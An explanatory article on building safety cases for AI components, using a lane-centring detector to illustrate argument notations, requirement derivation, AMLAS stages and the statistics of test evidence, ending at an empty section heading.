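# Building a safety case for an AI component: evidence, traceability, human validation and audit

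## What a safety case is and where AI enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes it as one kind of assurance case, a category that also includes security cases. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The argument applies only to the given setting, so a safety case for a car function on dry motorways does not justify using it in town.

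*Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), a paper on NASA's site, lists two reasons for a company to provide a written argument along with its test reports: the reader can trace each safety claim to its evidence, and a critic can more easily understand and review the reasoning.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, set off a series of fires. The explosion and fires destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to the House of Commons in November 1990. According to Wakeham's statement in Hansard (1990), Cullen found failures of communication and weak management control behind the immediate cause. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies,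 and Occidental had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But the inspection system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The central one was that the operator should assess its own installation, set out the result as a safety case and submit it to the regulator. A new installation would not start work until the regulator had accepted the case. Cullen also wanted the new rules mostly to set goals rather than prescribe measures, which helps to explain why an argument became necessary. An inspector can check whether a prescribed valve has been fitted, but an operator required to "control the risk of fire" has to argue that its measures are enough.

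The first offshore Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The European Union passed its own offshore safety directive in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Aerospace, rail and nuclear power also use safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their growing role in AI governance. For automated vehicles, a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) points to the standards UL 4600 and PAS 1881. It also mentions similar earlier work in the nuclear industry, so Cullen is better credited with the offshore regime than with the idea of a safety case.

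### Claim, argument and evidence

Every safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is the material that ultimately supports the claim, such as a test report or a design document. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

The example from here on is lane centring, a function that continuously steers a car to keep it within its lane. A camera films the road, a trained model detects the lane markings, and a controller adjusts the steering. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) covers a function like this for highway driving.

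Leave the trained model aside for a moment and consider only the steering. Suppose the engineers want to claim that, on motorways, the driver can always overpower the function. They have two findings (the numbers are invented):

- The function never applies more than 3 newton metres of torque to the steering wheel. A bench-test report supports this.
- Every driver can hold the wheel against 3 newton metres. A report on trials with drivers supports this.

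The argument is that the driver can override the function, because the function cannot apply more force than the weakest driver can resist.

The claim also depends on the function having no other route to the steering, which neither report covers. If a faulty motor can turn the wheel without passing through the torque limiter, the claim is false even though both reports are correct. An engineer could easily miss this when reading only the two reports, but has a better chance of noticing it when reading the argument.

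Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, turns such an argument into a diagram. Claims become goals, in rectangles. A parallelogram holds the strategy, meaning the reasoning step between a goal and the goals below it. A circle holds a solution, which is GSN's name for a reference to a piece of evidence. Laid out as text, the steering argument looks like this:

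```
G1  Goal: on motorways, the driver can always overpower lane centring
├─ in context of  C1  Context: the driver's hands are on the wheel
└─ supported by   S1  Strategy: compare greatest applied torque
    │                 with least resisting torque
    ├─ in context of  A1  Assumption: no other route to the steering
    ├─ supported by   G2  Goal: the function never applies over 3 Nm
    │   └─ supported by  Sn1  Solution: bench-test report
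    └─ supported by   G3  Goal: every driver can resist 3 Nm
        └─ supported by  Sn2  Solution: driver-trial report
```

In the drawn version, a line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a line with a hollow arrowhead means "in context of". Ovals marked A contain assumptions, and ovals marked J contain justifications, which give the author's reasons for choosing a claim or strategy. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed that line of argument. The diagram must not contain loops, because a goal in a loop would support itself.

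The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument node optional where the audience will find the step obvious, and lets the author write context into the claim itself. The same case in CAE:

```
Claim: on motorways, with hands on the wheel, the driver can
       always overpower lane centring
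└─ Argument: compare greatest applied torque with least resisting torque
    ├─ Side claim: the function has no other route to the steering
    ├─ Sub-claim: the function never applies over 3 Nm
    │   └─ Evidence: bench-test report
    └─ Sub-claim: every driver can resist 3 Nm
        └─ Evidence: driver-trial report
```

The two layouts differ most in how they treat the route to the steering. A GSN assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. In the CAE version it is a side claim, a statement that justifies the step from the sub-claims to the claim above, and it needs support of its own. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often omit side claims when outlining a case, and say that a real application would have to spell them out and justify them. (A GSN author can do the same by turning the assumption into another goal.)

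Bloomfield and colleagues also limit the author to five kinds of step, which came out of a study of actual safety cases. The author may:

- split a claim into parts;
- replace it with a claim about an equivalent object;
- define some vague part of it more precisely;
- calculate or prove a value;
- attach evidence directly.

The restriction makes unsupported steps in the reasoning harder to hide. However, neither notation makes an argument true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly for GSN.

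### Who writes the case, who assesses it and who accepts it

British offshore law gives each role to a different party. The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, and for a production platform they work as follows.

The operator writes the case and must show in it, among other things, that its management system is adequate, that it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, and that it has assessed the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures against them.

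An independent verifier reports on the safety-critical parts of the installation, and the operator must consider any reservations before submitting the case. To count as independent, the verifier must not examine anything he or she is, or has ever been, responsible for. The verifier checks the equipment, while the case as a whole goes to the competent authority, which for oil and gas is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly.

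The competent authority decides whether to accept the safety case. The operator must submit the case at least six months before starting operations, unless the authority allows a shorter period, and may not operate until the authority accepts it.

Acceptance therefore permits operation, but on continuing conditions. The operator must follow the safety procedures described in the case and can be prosecuted if it does not. It must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years. A material change, such as moving the platform, needs fresh acceptance. The authority can order revisions, and if it does not accept them, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. Responsibility for safety does not pass to the regulator, and Wakeham told the Commons in 1990 that it would always remain primarily with the operator.

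Other industries divide the work differently, but they also have an author, an assessor and an accepting authority. For AI systems, Lee and colleagues expect developers to build the case, regulators to check it before approval, and audit bodies to keep developers accountable as versions change. Where no law names an accepting authority, somebody still has to decide whether to accept the case. If the developer alone writes, checks and accepts it, the case lacks the outside scrutiny central to Cullen's scheme.

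### When the AI is part of the system

AI can enter a safety case in two ways, which need different remedies. In the first, the system contains an AI component, meaning a trained model that performs a function inside the system, such as the lane-marking detector. The case then has to show that the model's behaviour is safe enough.

An engineer can write the torque limiter's rule in one line, "never apply more than 3 newton metres", then review the code against it and test at the boundary. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for the detector, because a lane marking may be white or yellow, solid or broken, half worn away, wet, in shadow, or next to a tar seam that looks much like it. Instead, the developers collect example images in which people have marked the lines, and train the model until its output matches. These examples take the place of a specification, but they can never cover every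 road.

Conventional safety work relies on that specification. Engineers break the system into parts with known behaviour, analyse how each can fail, and check each against its requirements. Lee and colleagues say the resulting confidence depends on predictability, with the same inputs producing the same outputs. A finished lane detector may return the same answer each time it gets the same image, but on the road it will almost never get the same image twice. Good results on one stretch of road do not guarantee good results on a slightly different one.

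Lee and colleagues add other difficulties, including abilities that developers discover only after training, tests with no agreed right answer, and updates by an outside supplier that the system's owner does not control. They are concerned mainly with generative and frontier models, and these difficulties matter less for a lane detector. People can mark the true position of the lines in a test image, and a carmaker that controls its own model can freeze it before release. The missing specification remains a problem. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) likewise warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning, because it is driven by data.

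The argument therefore has to differ. For a sensor that includes machine learning, Bloomfield and colleagues base confidence on results from real and simulated trials and on the quality of the development process, including its data. Engineers can now draw on published guidance and examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and reusable argument patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies a newer specification for AI in road vehicles to an object detector.

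### When an AI tool drafts the case

The second way AI can enter a safety case is as a tool that drafts the hazards, requirements, tests or argument steps in it, even if the product is a plain mechanical valve. Each such record is called an AI-drafted item.

The attraction is easy to see from the amount of writing involved, which begins with hazard analysis. Three methods come up repeatedly in automotive work:

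- Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the step in which engineers identify hazardous events and rate the risk of each.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "more", "less", "late" or "reverse" to what the system should do, and asks what each deviation could cause.
- Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that cause danger when the controller gives them, fails to give them, or gets their timing or duration wrong.

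A study by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, shows how many requirements a single driving function can generate. The analysts examined a generic lane-centring system, following the concept phase of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They used HAZOP, STPA and a functional failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the ways each function can fail and the effects of each failure. Before anyone had written a test or an argument, they had 5 safety goals for the vehicle and 73 requirements, of which 47 were functional safety requirements and 26 were additional safety requirements.

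A language model can produce a list of that length in minutes, and the list will probably look professional. This is where the usual method comes under strain. A reviewer who receives a fluent, specific hazard list from an experienced colleague has some reason to think that the colleague did the analysis. The same list from an AI tool gives much weaker grounds for that inference, because the tool can produce the wording of an analysis without anyone having done one. (How often such drafts are wrong is a matter for measurement.)

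A competent reader can catch a wrong entry in a hazard list, but a missing one is harder to notice. A drafted list for lane centring might sensibly include drifting out of the lane, steering too sharply and switching off without warning, but omit the car following old painted lines through roadworks where temporary markings have moved the lane. Nobody then writes a requirement or a test for that hazard, and the safety argument that relies on the list still looks complete. One of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's sample diagrams includes the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". An omission like this one makes that assumption false, but nothing in the diagram shows it.

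More road testing is a poor way to find hazards missing from the list, since engineers choose many of their tests from that list. A competent engineer has to check the draft for omissions as well as errors, and record the decision to accept, correct or reject each item before it enters the case. The lane detector requires evidence of how the model behaves on real roads. A company that uses AI in both ways has to both review the draft and gather the road evidence, and good results from one don't replace the other.

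## Turning a system hazard into a claim about the AI component

Before gathering road evidence for the lane detector, engineers have to decide what the evidence should show. They start with a dangerous movement of the car and work back from it to the model. "The detector is accurate" is a poor starting claim because a detection error can harm people only if it makes the car move the wrong way.

### From the hazard to the model

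Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues turn a system hazard into a claim about an AI component, using the example of lane centring on a US highway. Their system consists of a camera, image pre-processing, a lane detector, a lane tracker and a steering controller. The tracker uses the detected markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the controller steers using that estimate. Only the detector is a trained model, but the system boundary must include all five parts because a fault in any of them could make the car leave its lane.

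The next part is the operating context, which carmakers call the operational design domain. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (about 70 mph). Overtaking is out of scope. A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so safety limits worked out for it don't carry over to a wider van or a narrower lane.

The hazard is an unintended lane departure or a collision. Engineers write a system safety requirement to address it and allocate part of that requirement to perception, which consists of the pre-processing, detector and tracker. They then work out what the detector must do and restate that as scores a developer can test a model against.

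| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area in all conditions of the operating context, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Keep the error in the car's estimated sideways position from exceeding 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; extrapolate for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| AI component | Place both lane boundaries within tolerance; ignore marks that are not lane markings; find the real ones; leave fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detection |
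| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average squared position error below 0.66 m |

A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours of driving, and perception gets just under half of that allowance. Extrapolating means continuing from earlier markings when the detector supplies none. Recall is the share of real markings that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. If the 94 frames and the 0.94 seconds describe the same gap, the camera delivers 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers about 44 metres.

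### What gets lost between the levels

The biggest loss comes in the last step, which turns limits on consecutive bad frames into averages. Suppose a detector works perfectly for an hour at 100 frames a second, except that under one bridge it puts a marking a metre out of place for 200 frames in a row. Its accuracy is above 0.999, far better than the model requirement. But it may still have broken the perception requirement, which allows only 143 bad frames in a row.

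Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues try to account for this. They assume that errors persist, so that the chance of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and they want the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial failure rate must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities together reproduces their figure:

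```
P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × ... × 1.05¹⁴²P  <  6 × 10⁻¹⁰      gives  P < 0.027
```

If that is the calculation, the "probability" starts at 0.027, grows by 5% a frame, and passes the maximum possible value of 1 after about 74 frames. Capping it at 1 would relax the limit on P to roughly 0.24, so the result depends heavily on a modelling choice that is missing from the final requirement.

The paper then sets the accuracy requirement at 0.889 instead of 0.973, which allows about four times as many errors. It attributes the change to mitigations elsewhere in the architecture and to offline validation results, but specifies neither. The recall and precision limits are still based on the stricter error rate of 0.027.

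The limit on frames without a detection relies on a different assumption, that each frame is independent of the one before. It counts correct blanks as well as misses, which makes sense because the tracker gets no new information in either case. The paper turns "fewer than 94 in a row" into a maximum share of 0.798. If frames are independent, the probability of 94 blanks in a row is then 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. On a real road, however, blanks cluster where the paint has worn away or when the sun is low.

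The position requirement is faulty because it sets a limit in metres on a mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it permits a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that perception allows.

These scores also apply to only one part of the operating context, which the paper calls a partial operational domain. Its example starts with sunny weather and then adds rain. The engineers have to repeat the exercise until the parts together cover every condition that affects the detector. They may leave out conditions that make no difference (air temperature, perhaps), but should record the omission.

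This guidance is preliminary, with the full derivations to follow, and averages are not expected to cover everything. Under it, a team that finds a reproducible failure during validation must remove it and repeat the safety process, however good the scores are. The guidance also includes a written reason for each link between levels. Without those reasons, an outsider would see only "accuracy at least 0.889" and have no way to question it.

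### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), the York guidance first published in 2021, includes this kind of derivation in a complete process for one AI component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives its current form. Each stage produces records, which AMLAS calls artefacts, and an argument that uses them.

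| Stage | Main artefacts | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets them in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements and the results of validating them | They are a valid translation of the allocated requirements, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; generation log; validation results | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model |
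| 4. Learning | The model, its development log and internal test results | The way the team developed the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Results on separate data, and a justification of that data | The model meets each ML safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Log of deployment assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results | The allocated requirements still hold once the component is in the system |

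For every stage there is an argument pattern, a reusable GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. The author of a case fills in the blanks. With the lane detector in place of "{ML component}", the stage 1 pattern looks like this:

```
G1.1  Goal: the lane detector satisfies its allocated system safety
│     requirements in the defined environment
├─ in context of  C1.1  Context: description of the highway environment
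├─ in context of  C1.2  Context: description of the lane-centring system
├─ in context of  C1.3  Context: description of the lane detector
├─ in context of  C1.4  Context: requirements allocated to the detector
├─ in context of  A1.1  Assumption: the system safety process has
│                       identified those requirements
└─ supported by   S1.1  Strategy: argue over development and deployment
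    ├─ supported by  the requirements argument (stage 2)
    └─ supported by  the deployment argument (stage 6)
```

Assumption A1.1 is easy to overlook but important, because a team can complete all six stages without noticing a hazard that the original analysis missed, such as the old painted lines at roadworks. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

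Their worked example is a detector for stop signs. Stage 1 gives it three requirements:

- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

None of these makes sense without the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames a second (an invented rate), a false-alarm probability just under 1% would allow up to 18 phantom stop signs a minute. That could be safe only if the decision software waits for several detections before it brakes.

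Stage 2 replaces the three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false alarms and how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. A detector that misses more signs but boxes the rest more tightly could therefore keep the same score. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, which includes working out real distances from the video images.

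The model must also reach that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and in stage 3 the team needs data for every viable one. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car is for Britain, so somebody has to remove the irrelevant signs. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

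Stage 5 uses verification data that the developers have not worked with and that deliberately over-represents hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so in stage 6 the team repeats the verification on the actual hardware.

The stages also feed back into one another. An AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was already in clinical use when a new hazard emerged. The tool could classify the tissue correctly but mark too little of it on the map, so the team had to reopen the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

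The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page lists published examples, including wildfire detection by satellite, emergency braking for pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Stages 1 and 2 were a significant challenge for the AI Clinician because sepsis and the healthcare setting are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. They also list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question, and the lane-centring figures support them.

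### Choosing what kind of claim to make

Every claim so far has been a limit the component must meet. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. Four of their claim types cover most of the choices the author of a safety case faces, and each needs something different before anyone can test it.

- An absolute claim states outright that the system is acceptably safe for a purpose, for example "lane centring is acceptably safe on motorways". Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. Lee and colleagues treat it as a placeholder for more specific claims, with limits that a test could show the system to exceed.
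- A marginal claim states that the system is no worse than a baseline, for example "the new detector is at least as safe as the version now on the road". The tester needs the baseline itself, the same tasks for both, and a margin fixed in advance. There also has to be some reason to think the baseline safe enough.
- A threshold claim states that a measured risk is below a number. It needs a reason for the number and a method of estimating the risk. Perception's limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour amounts to one failure in about 213 million hours, which no test drive can check directly.
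- A capability-limited claim states that the system is unable to do the harmful thing, for example "the function cannot apply more than 3 newton metres to the wheel". Here the tester inspects whatever enforces the limit and tries to defeat it. The claim is harder to support when the inability lies in the model's own behaviour, as some claims about frontier models require.

Any of these can carry conditions, such as "in daylight" or "while the monitor is working". The evidence then has to show that the system stays within the conditions, or detects that it has left them and moves to a safe state.

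The argument has to suit the claim. Lee and colleagues describe six types:

- demonstrative, which shows that layers of safeguards together are enough;
- comparative, which sets the system against a baseline;
- risk-based, which relies on an estimate of risk or on following a risk framework;
- causal, which explains a past failure and shows that the fix removes its cause;
- capability-oriented, which shows that something prevents the harmful behaviour;
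- normative, which relies on compliance with a recognised standard.

Their evidence falls into seven types: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, field data, and analysis of the model's internal workings. The types overlap on purpose. For instance, compliance with a framework appears under both risk-based and normative arguments. In either place it is a weak argument unless someone has shown that systems built under the framework are safe, which is often harder to establish than compliance.

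The paper also assembles these parts into reusable templates and four worked patterns, which cover hazards discovered only during evaluation, tasks with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that involve several thresholds. This work responds to gaps in the literature, where comparative claims often left the baseline's own safety undefined and no more than 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after release.

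### A comparison with human reviewers

Lee and colleagues try the pattern for tasks with no right answer on a government system for evaluating tenders. Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle their differences by discussion or with a third party. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of them. There is no correct score to check against, so Lee and colleagues make a marginal claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

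They tested it on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments, and human–AI pairs in 2.8%. They concluded that the AI review could safely be used alongside the existing process or replace part of it.

Their figures support less than that. The pattern calls for a limit on the difference between the two processes, and the difference here is −0.2 percentage points. But when the authors apply their 5% limit, they compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. By that test a human–AI pair with 4.9% inconsistency would also pass, even though it disagreed far more often than the humans did. (Whether 200 cases can establish a gap of 0.2 points at all is a question of statistics.)

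Agreement is also a doubtful measure of safety. If GPT-4o and the human reviewer both favour long, polished bids, they will agree with each other and treat a small supplier unfairly. The claim covers fairness, which the authors say they measured, but they report rates only for inconsistency. They left out a normative argument on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts two human reviewers. That acceptance shows that the baseline is lawful and familiar, but gives little indication of how often two reviewers get a tender wrong.

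The evidence supports a narrower claim, that replacing one reviewer with GPT-4o did not noticeably increase disagreement on synthetic tenders. That might still justify a further trial with real bids.

### Connecting the component to the whole system

AMLAS takes the hazards and the allocated requirements as given, so somebody has to argue for them elsewhere. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a whole-system argument for this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It should weigh safety alongside other ethical issues, bring the social and technical sides together, and build on established safety practice. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument* page, it joins three existing methods:

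- Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE) deals with the ethical case for using the system at all.
- Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) deals with the whole system in its surroundings.
- AMLAS deals with each machine-learning component.

For lane centring, the ethical argument might cover who benefits and who carries the risk. The driver gets a less tiring journey, while a motorcyclist in the next lane takes on some of the danger without having agreed to it. The system argument would cover what the car does when the detector fails and whether the driver can take over in time, and it would produce the requirements that AMLAS starts from. The detector's safety case would then support one part of the system argument.

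Joining them this way turns AMLAS's assumption about the requirements into a claim that needs its own support. It also lets a reviewer reject the car even after accepting the detector, because the detector might meet every requirement while the function is still unacceptable because drivers stop watching the road. The people who accept the case still have to decide how much risk to motorcyclists is justified by convenience for drivers, since the framework can't determine that.

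Paterson and colleagues think developers often ask whether the technology is safe when they should ask about the system it belongs to. They add that people in healthcare rarely define where one system or service ends and the next begins.

### Three common failures

A team can wrongly draw the boundary round the lane detector alone without noticing the mistake. On a stretch with no markings, the detector would correctly report nothing and pass. But the tracker, with no limit set, would keep extrapolating the old lane for three seconds and 93 metres. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues avoid this by limiting extrapolation to 0.94 seconds. A team can find such gaps by listing every part that could cause each hazard, including the driver, and checking that each part has a requirement.

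Another mistake is to write a requirement that no test could show to be violated. The same paper gives an example in a standard engineering format: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions to the tracker. A detector whose positions are two metres out satisfies this requirement, because it still outputs the positions it detected. The team can also explain away any miss by saying that the marking wasn't visible. The paper's own format for component requirements has fields for the context, metric, limit, number of frames, probability of failure and confidence, though it leaves the confidence entry to later work. A simpler precaution is to write down, before testing, a result that would count as failure.

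A metric can also be testable but have little to do with harm. The paper identifies three errors as most likely to make the car steer wrongly: reporting a marking where there is none, placing one too close to the car, and missing a real one. Placing a marking too far away is less critical. An accuracy score counts all four errors equally, so a developer could raise it by correcting only the markings placed too far away, which would make the car hardly any safer.

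## Judging how much a piece of evidence supports

Suppose the lane-centring team receives a report from a supplier: the detector found 99.95% of the lane markings in 100,000 images. The number looks good, but it doesn't tell an engineer which claim the report supports, or how well. Four questions help, with this report or any other piece of evidence:

- Does it bear on this claim? If the claim is about the car's position in its lane, finding a marking isn't enough, because the detector may find it and place it a metre out.
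- Is it independent of training? If the developers trained or tuned the model on some of the 100,000 images, the score partly measures how well the model fits images it has already processed.
- Does it cover the operating context? Images from dry motorways in July leave out snow and low winter sun.
- Could it have come out against the claim? If the supplier removed every image in which the labellers disagreed about the line, many of the likely failures went too.

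A "no" often narrows what the evidence supports without making it worthless. Images from dry motorways can still support a claim about dry motorways.

An assessor can calculate how likely a test is to give a clean result even if the claim is false. A detector that misses 1% of markings has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent frames without a miss, so a clean result on 100 frames is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The same detector would get through 1,000 frames without a miss only about once in 23,000 attempts.

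### How many trials a claim needs

Take an invented test with an invented claim, that the detector misses the marking in at most 0.1% of frames that contain one. Each such frame is a trial. If the trials are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or worse to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

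```
0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2      so n = 2,995
```

Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives nearly the same answer. The team needs about 4,740 trials if it allows one miss and about 6,290 if it allows two. Before testing, it has to choose how many misses to allow. A team that plans 2,995 trials, sees one miss and carries on to 4,740 has given the detector two ways to pass, and a detector exactly at the limit would pass nearly 8% of the time.

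This is what "95% confidence" means in classical statistics. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that it is very different from a 95% probability that the claim is true. To get that probability, the team also has to say how plausible the claim was before the test.

A test that allows no misses can also reject a good detector. If the detector's true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of missing at least once in 2,995 trials. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore calculates sample sizes that give a good enough perception system at least an 80% chance of passing. For this hypothetical detector, that takes about 19,400 trials, with up to 12 misses allowed.

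Numbers like these are manageable for a limit of 0.1%, but not for the limits that apply to the whole car. Showing that perception meets its limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 640 million hours of driving without a failure. Using several perception subsystems can reduce the testing, because the car fails only when all of them fail together, so each can meet a looser limit. The reduction depends on their errors being almost uncorrelated. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that, even with weakly correlated errors, the best case is 36.9 billion test frames for two subsystems and about 5 billion for three.

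### Frames from the same drive

Now suppose the team tests 3,000 frames and sees no misses. That is just over the 2,995 it needs, but the frames come from 60 drives, with 50 frames from each. Frames from one drive share the same weather, road paint and dirt on the camera, so a detector that copes with one will probably cope with the others. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation that is 0 when frames from the same drive are no more alike than frames from different drives, and 1 when they all give the same result. If it is 0.2, the 3,000 frames count for far fewer trials:

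```
design effect    = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2  = 10.8
effective trials = 3,000 / 10.8        ≈ 278
upper limit      = 1 − 0.05^(1/278)    ≈ 1.1%
```

The test therefore supports the claim that the miss rate is at most about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed limit. Taking more frames from the same 60 drives would hardly help, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed 60 / 0.2, or 300. At 50 frames a drive, the team would need about 650 drives to support the original claim.

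The weak point in this calculation is the correlation of 0.2. A test with no misses doesn't show how misses cluster, so the team has to estimate the correlation from earlier versions of the detector or from tests the detector failed. The design effect is also approximate when there are no misses to average.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about whether the tests are independent in the calculation, instead of assuming a value for their correlation. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Tests without a failure raise the assessor's confidence at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall, because it has become more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the checking procedure misses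 failures.

That result is deliberately pessimistic because it is the worst case over every set of beliefs that fits what the assessor knows. It doesn't apply to software simple enough to contain no faults, but Salako and Zhao don't expect automated vehicles, which rely on machine learning, to be that simple. After the lane detector has gone a very long run without a miss, somebody should check the labels and the choice of roads before adding more frames.

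### Test images

Test images can show how often the detector fails in conditions like those in the images. Paterson and colleagues require the data to resemble what the system will encounter, include all the conditions that matter, have accurate labels, and contain enough examples of each class.

The final verification data deliberately favours hard cases, so it needn't be complete or balanced, and its score does not estimate the miss rate on the road. Suppose the detector misses 0.05% of markings in clear weather and 2% in heavy rain (again, invented figures). If half the verification frames show heavy rain, the overall miss rate in that data is about 1%. If the car meets heavy rain in 5% of its driving, the miss rate on the road is about 0.15%. The team should report each condition separately, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. It also needs to decide whether a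 2% miss rate is acceptable for someone driving in heavy rain, whatever the average.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that a representative image test set is possible in many domains. The people who build one usually choose categories and fill each with whatever images they can find. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it lacks the guarantees of a random sample. Adding more images doesn't remove the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that well-known image classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had collected them the same way as the originals. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy scores.

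The objection is serious for images collected from the web. A carmaker is in a better position, because it can record every trip its test fleet makes and sample those trips at random. Goldman and Tsotsos allow a similar exception for a hospital that tests a model on all its X-rays from one year, if its X-rays change little from year to year. The carmaker's sample would still represent only the roads, seasons and drivers recorded in the fleet's trips.

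Random selection can also cause a problem if the team applies it to frames instead of drives. At 31 metres per second and 100 frames a second, the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so if the team shuffles its frames before dividing them into training and test sets, most test frames will have a near-duplicate in the training set. Dividing by drive is better, and dividing by stretch of road is better still, because two drives along the same road show the same worn paint.

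Test data can leak in less obvious ways. Paterson and colleagues let a team save effort by starting from a network already trained for an autonomous truck, and in that case somebody should check whether the truck's training data included any of the test images. Repeated testing is another route. Suppose a team has ten candidate detectors, all with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1%, and gives each a fresh test of 2,995 trials. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Paterson and colleagues deal with this by having developers choose between candidates on internal test data, and run the verification data only on the model they think is ready. If that model fails and the developers use the failures to retrain it, they need new verification data. (A frontier model may also recognise a test as a test, a problem lane detectors don't have.)

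### Simulation and formal proof

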